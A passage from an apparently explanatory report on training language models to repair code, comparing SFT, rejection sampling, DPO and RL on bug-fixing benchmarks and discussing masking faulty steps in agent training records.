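The evaluation covered the kinds of bugs used in training and 20 new kinds. It also used LiveCodeBench to test whether the models could still write programs from scratch. The original model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench.

| Training | Familiar bugs fixed | New kinds of bugs fixed | Unnecessary change, new kinds | LiveCodeBench |
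|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| RL | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Unnecessary change measures how much further a repair is from the buggy program than the smallest known repair is, on a scale where 1 would mean replacing everything. The SFT model made tiny edits, but it had mostly learned to undo the particular bugs in its training data. It fixed fewer than half of the new kinds of bugs and lost nearly 15 points on LiveCodeBench.

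This is compatible with the finding that light edits to a model's failed mathematics attempts did little harm elsewhere. Those edits preserved the student model's own writing, whereas Zhu and colleagues repaired programs from an existing dataset. A small change to a buggy program can still produce a repair far from what the model would write. Rejection sampling, which used the model's own repairs, lowered the LiveCodeBench score by less than half as much as SFT did.

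RL taught the model to make smaller edits, and this carried over to real bugs. On a set of Java bugs that people had written, the model changed an average of 35 tokens after RL, compared with 52 before. It fixed 7.0% of the bugs, about the same as the 7.4% it fixed before RL.

### Choosing a form for the task

The correction alone is the natural choice for training a model to answer directly, because the user sees only the first attempt. The LiveCodeBench results are a reason not to replace much of this data with repair exercises. If the model reasons before it answers, examples that include a mistake and its correction in the reasoning may also help, as they did in Tsui's experiment.

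For debugging, the masked dialogue fits better because the prompt will contain the failed program and the test report. If the model will be fixing its own code, the failures should come from a recent version of it, since Kumar and colleagues found that skill at repairing stored mistakes didn't carry over to new ones. Some examples should start with a correct program that the model leaves unchanged, but too many of these can teach it never to change anything. If the developer has the resources for RL, the evidence favours using it for this task.

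Agents that run their own tests produce long records that mix useful steps with mistakes. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compared training on such records with and without masking the faulty steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, masking raised the share of bugs fixed from 40.2% to 42.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

Slinko and colleagues, who masked wrong steps in unsuccessful attempts, also saw a small gain on this benchmark. Their agent fixed 32.2% of the bugs, versus 30.9% for one trained only on successful attempts. They caution that the method depends on the model that marks the steps. If it marks a sound step as wrong, the student loses useful data, and if it misses an error, the student learns the error.

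Masking can also help in single answers that eventually succeed. In *ROSS*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.2 judge which passages in a model's earlier correct answers were worth learning. Masking the other passages raised the LiveCodeBench score to 61.1%, from 59.1% when training on the same answers in full. A second coding benchmark rose by only 0.4 points. In code, most of the masked passages were unnecessary exploration, so the gain may come more from masking detours than from masking mistakes.

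When an agent runs a test to reproduce a bug, the test should fail, so masking every step with a failed test would remove a useful habit from the training data. *SWE-Lego* therefore masks steps such as malformed commands but keeps those that reproduce bugs or run tests. *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents to design hardware, also keeps steps that cause compiler errors, so that the agent learns to diagnose and recover from them. No published comparison tests that choice separately. Keeping steps with compiler errors may teach the agent to write some faulty code, but an agent that can compile and test its work has a chance to fix that code before anyone uses it.
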